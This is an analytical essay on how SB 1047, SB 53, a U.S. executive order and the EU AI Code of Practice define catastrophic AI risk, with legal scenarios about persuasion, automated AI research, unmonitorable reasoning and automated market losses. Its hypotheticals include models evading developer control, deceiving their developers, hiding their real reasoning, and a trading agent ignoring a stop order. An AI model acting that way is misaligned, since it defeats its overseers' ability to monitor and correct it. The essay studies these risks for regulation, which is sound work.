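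Under SB 1047, persuasion could qualify through the catch-all clause if it led to a grave harm to public safety and security. A stolen election may be worse than $500 million in damage, but it need not injure anyone or destroy anything. Every listed item can be met by casualties, and two can be met by financial damage instead, so a court would have little to compare with the election. A regulator could fairly reply that the clause would be useless if it covered only harms that already met a listed item, but even if it excludes stolen elections, it can still cover physical disasters that the list leaves out. If a model tricked people out of $500 million with little supervision, that would probably meet the item on autonomous crime, so a regulator would not need the clause.

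SB 53's list is closed and does not include persuasion. It does include extortion and "theft by false pretense", so an autonomous fraud could qualify if it cost more than $1 billion in a single incident. If a model cheated a million people separately over a year, the developer could argue that there were a million incidents. LawAI has the same worry about deaths, because a model might threaten hundreds of people through separate channels at different times.

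A closed list may look open to the people who have to follow it. The law firm Goodwin writes that catastrophic risk "includes scenarios such as" help with weapons, autonomous crime and evasion of control. A client who read only that sentence might reasonably ask whether a very persuasive model also counts. The rest of the summary suggests that it doesn't, by contrasting catastrophic risk with more immediate concerns such as misinformation.

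A regulator could also cite a clause at the end of SB 53 that requires the law to be construed liberally "to effectuate its purposes". The clause might support a broader reading of a listed word such as "cyberattack", but a court would have to read the law much more liberally to add persuasion to the list.

The Code names harmful manipulation as a risk, and its description covers both distorting people's beliefs and a significant increase in persuasive ability, especially in long conversations and where people can't detect the influence. A signatory whose model out-argued debate champions would therefore find it hard to justify skipping the assessment, even though it is debatable whether a model that wins arguments with accurate facts is distorting anyone's beliefs.

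### Automated AI research

None of the three American definitions names the ability to do an AI laboratory's research. The research itself harms nobody, but the worry is that models with this ability could produce more dangerous successors faster than people can check them.

The regulator's best argument under the executive order relies on the words before the examples, which cover a model that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks. A model skilled at AI research might do much of the modifying itself. The developer could reply that the order would apply to the modified model once it existed, and that applying it earlier might extend it to any good programming assistant. The weapons example somewhat supports the regulator's argument, because it also covers a capability that does harm only indirectly. But the path from automated research to injury is longer, and the order is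 no clearer about how remote a risk can be than the clause in *Johnson* was.

SB 1047 dealt with the capability in a duty instead of the definition. Before training, a developer would have had to describe how its tests addressed the possibility that the model could modify models or "create another covered model" in a way that might cause a critical harm. The bill would thus have made developers examine the capability without treating it as a harm in itself, which is sensible because the danger depends on what the capability leads to.

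SB 53's definition covers the risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to a disaster involving "a frontier model" that does one of the listed things. It does not clearly require the two models to be the same, which could decide whether the law covers a model whose own capability is not listed. Suppose a company uses one model to design another, which then escapes control and disables several hospitals. The regulator could argue that using the first model contributed to a disaster involving the second. The developer could answer that the legislature meant the same model throughout, and that a court shouldn't base a major duty on the word "a". The regulator's reading fits the grammar, but the risk would still have to be foreseeable when the company used the first model.

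SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models used within the company, where most automated AI research would happen. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Both duties depend on the same closed list, so a company that sees no way automated research could lead to a listed disaster can leave the subject out.

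The Code's description of loss of control includes "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as a way the risk may arise. A signatory therefore has to consider automated research when it assesses that risk.

### Reasoning that is hard to monitor

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. If the steps become unreadable, or stop reflecting how the model reached its answer, the developer loses a useful check, even if the model has done nothing wrong.

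The executive order's third example covers evasion of human oversight through "deception or obfuscation". A judge applying *noscitur a sociis* would probably read "obfuscation" in light of "deception" and require deliberate concealment. A model whose reasoning is merely hard to follow would not meet that requirement. The regulator could point to the word "permitting" at the start of the example, since unreadable reasoning makes evasion possible whether or not anyone intends it. But the order also refers to high performance "at tasks", and being hard to read isn't a task. The developer would probably win, but only after a dispute over the wording.

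SB 1047 defines critical harm by its results, so a loss of visibility would not meet the definition. It might count as a safety incident if it amounted to a critical failure of controls and demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53's item on deception mentions a developer's "monitoring" but requires a model to use "deceptive techniques" against the developer. Confusing reasoning alone would not meet that requirement. It is not clearly an evasion of control either, because the developer can still switch the model off.

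The Code lists a lack of "explainability or transparency" among possible sources of risk. It also defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, and does not require intent. A model could therefore meet the definition if its written reasoning regularly gave its developer the wrong idea of why it acted. The same behaviour would be much harder to fit into SB 53, which does not define "deceptive techniques".

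### A lawful billion-dollar loss

Suppose several companies use AI agents to trade, and one morning the agents all start selling. Every order is legal, but investors lose more than a billion dollars before the market recovers.

The executive order's general standard mentions "national economic security", so a regulator would not need the examples to show that economic harm can count. But none of the examples is mainly about the economy, and a billion dollars is a very small share of the value of American markets. The lack of a severity threshold also favours the developer here, because a regulator cannot cite a figure that the loss exceeds. A model that could repeatedly close the stock exchange would be more likely to meet the standard.

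Under SB 1047, the loss is large enough, but lawful trading can't fall under the item on autonomous crime. The regulator would have to argue under the catch-all clause that a billion dollars is comparable to $500 million. The developer could answer that the clause requires a harm to public safety and security. The bill lists "economic security" separately from safety when it defines critical infrastructure, which suggests that its drafters would have mentioned the economy in the catch-all clause if they had wanted to include it. The developer's argument seems stronger, though the bill never defines "security".

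SB 53 does not cover an ordinary market fall, because lawful trading is not on its list and the law separately excludes losses in share value.

The exclusion leaves a gap, however, because it covers only losses of equity. Evasion of control does not have to be criminal, so a trading agent that ignored an order to stop and kept making legal trades could fall under the list. If it caused bond prices to collapse, the exclusion would not cover the losses. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, and a regulator could use *expressio unius* to argue that excluding shares alone leaves bonds in. The company could reply that the legislature plainly didn't want to treat price movements as property damage and named shares because they were the obvious case. Both readings are reasonable, so the exclusion settles the common case of share losses but leaves the rarer case of bond losses in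 doubt.

The Code includes economic security among the examples that signatories must draw on when they search for further risks, though it does not specify market damage as a risk that every signatory must assess. A sudden chain of automated sales would have several features the Code associates with systemic risk, such as speed and the ability to set off other failures. It would not matter whether anyone broke the law. The company would still have to decide that the risk was specific to the most advanced models, and it could note that much simpler programs can also sell shares too quickly.

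### Vague words inside the examples

Several of these cases depended on the meaning of a term in an example. SB 53's definitions do not cover "expert-level assistance", "meaningful human oversight" or "cyberattack", and each term can be read narrowly or broadly.

| Words | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert-level assistance" | Help that lets the user do what a weapons expert could do | Any answer as good as an expert would give |
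| "No meaningful human oversight" | Nobody was watching | People were watching but could not have understood or stopped the model |
| "Evading the control" of a developer or user | The model escapes restrictions meant to contain it | The model ignores an instruction |
| "Cyberattack" | The model damages or disables a system | The model enters a system without permission |

Suppose a model answers written questions about dangerous pathogens as well as a specialist does, but amateurs who use it in a laboratory trial succeed no more often than amateurs with a search engine. The model provides "expert-level" assistance if the term describes the quality of the answers, but not if it describes what the assistance achieves. The severity threshold doesn't resolve this question, because people who agree that a biological weapon could kill thousands may still disagree about whether this model would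 help.

This example sets no threshold, so a developer would still have to judge a matter of degree, as with the words "foreseeable and material risk". But the example does help by narrowing the subject to weapons and how useful the model's advice is. Engineers can design a test for that, while no single test could cover every risk to public safety.

"Meaningful human oversight" is more troublesome because the law does not specify whose oversight counts. Suppose a thief uses a model to drain bank accounts and checks its progress every hour. The more carefully the thief supervises the model, the less likely the theft is to fall within SB 53. That may be intentional, since existing criminal law can deal with the thief. But the legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a source of catastrophic risk, and most people would take that phrase to include a human hacker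 using an AI assistant. A court could not use the findings to remove the words about oversight, but it might use them to decide that an occasional glance from the thief is not "meaningful" oversight.

Different people can also control the same model. If a user removes a model's safeguards and tells it to run on outside computers, the model leaves its developer's control but remains under its user's. SB 53 covers evading the control of the "developer or user", so a regulator could argue that evading either one's control is enough. The developer could reply that the model did not evade anything, because the user took it.

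The Code has similar problems with words such as "sophisticated" and "significantly", but it gives readers more help. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code's safety rules, includes a recital under which signatories should resolve doubts about the lists of risks in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm is and how the AI Act defines systemic risk. The glossary provides that "including" introduces a minimum and is "indicative of further items of the set". This settles one dispute among drafters by making the named items compulsory, but readers still have to decide which unnamed items belong in the set.

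The Code also requires signatories to define measurable levels of capability for each of the four specified risks, including at least one level that their model has not reached. A company could define "significantly lowering the barriers" to a weapon as a certain score in a laboratory trial. This makes the example precise enough for engineers to use, but the company chooses the score. SB 53 also leaves the choice to companies, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the law sets no particular standards for what they publish.

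### What developers test

Supporters of lists can argue that a company can't test for everything and should start with the dangers that most people agree on. Testing takes time and expertise. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and that evaluators should have a doctorate, a substantial record or three years' experience in the relevant field. A team that specializes in pathogens can't easily switch to testing for election manipulation. A shared list also lets regulators compare companies, which is difficult if each one tests for something different.

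The opposing worry is that companies will address only the capabilities on the list. Executive Order 14409 shows this problem most clearly. Its classified cyber test might detect the ability behind the break-ins, but it would reveal little about the other four cases.

SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a financial reason to promise no more than they have to. If a company commits to testing for persuasion, which is not a listed danger, and then fails to run the test, the state could try to penalise it, but not a competitor that never promised the test. The company could argue that this promise was never part of its framework, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer would still advise putting the promise in a separate document or leaving it out.

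Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, disagreed about whether the law encourages companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. One thought it would, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk. Others replied that the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith and requires companies to publish summaries of their assessments anyway. The first commenter answered that companies don't have to discuss the risk in interviews and blog posts, so saying nothing there is still safest. If the first commenter is right, a company may speak more freely about an unlisted danger such as persuasion than about a listed one.

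A list also affects what employees can safely report. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI points out that this protection covers only the listed kinds of risk and seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to a single person. Under SB 53, the people most likely to notice an unlisted danger may have the least protection when they report it. For example, an engineer who believed a model was manipulating users on a large scale would have to find a legal violation before relying on California's protections.

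The Code requires signatories to search for risks beyond the four it lists and to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, so that the list does not become a limit. CSET notes that signatories must repeat their assessments and safeguards until every identified risk is acceptable. But the open-ended tests are part of analysing a risk that the signatory has already identified. The rules are also looser for unlisted risks, because a signatory may use other criteria if measurable capability levels would be unsuitable. A signatory could therefore follow the Code and still learn far more about the four listed risks than about any other.

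Developers' published frameworks give mixed evidence. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required close tracking of biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. No American statute named self-improvement at the time. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks also set thresholds for automated AI research. These companies evidently thought some capabilities outside the official American lists were worth testing for.

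OpenAI's revision also dropped persuasion from the capabilities that the framework tracked, leaving it to other company policies. Three months later, the EU published the final Code, which includes harmful manipulation among its specified risks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The timing fits the theory that companies test for what the lists name, but Google DeepMind had been doing its own research on manipulation and might have added the threshold anyway. OpenAI signed the Code and so committed to assess the danger that its framework had stopped tracking. The public may not see the result, because signatories have to publish summaries of their assessments only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

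Companies' lists and official lists also seem to have different purposes. All four legal texts name nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI's 2025 framework listed them as subjects for further research, not among the capabilities it tracked most closely. The framework also defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far above the threshold in SB 53. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level matters partly because of what human attackers could do with such a model, but SB 53 leaves out cyberattacks directed by humans.

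Companies may also influence lawmakers. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so a match between a company's list and a statute does not show which came first. A company that stopped testing for a danger after a law left it out would be better evidence. OpenAI's decision on persuasion is not such a case, because it came five months before California enacted SB 53.
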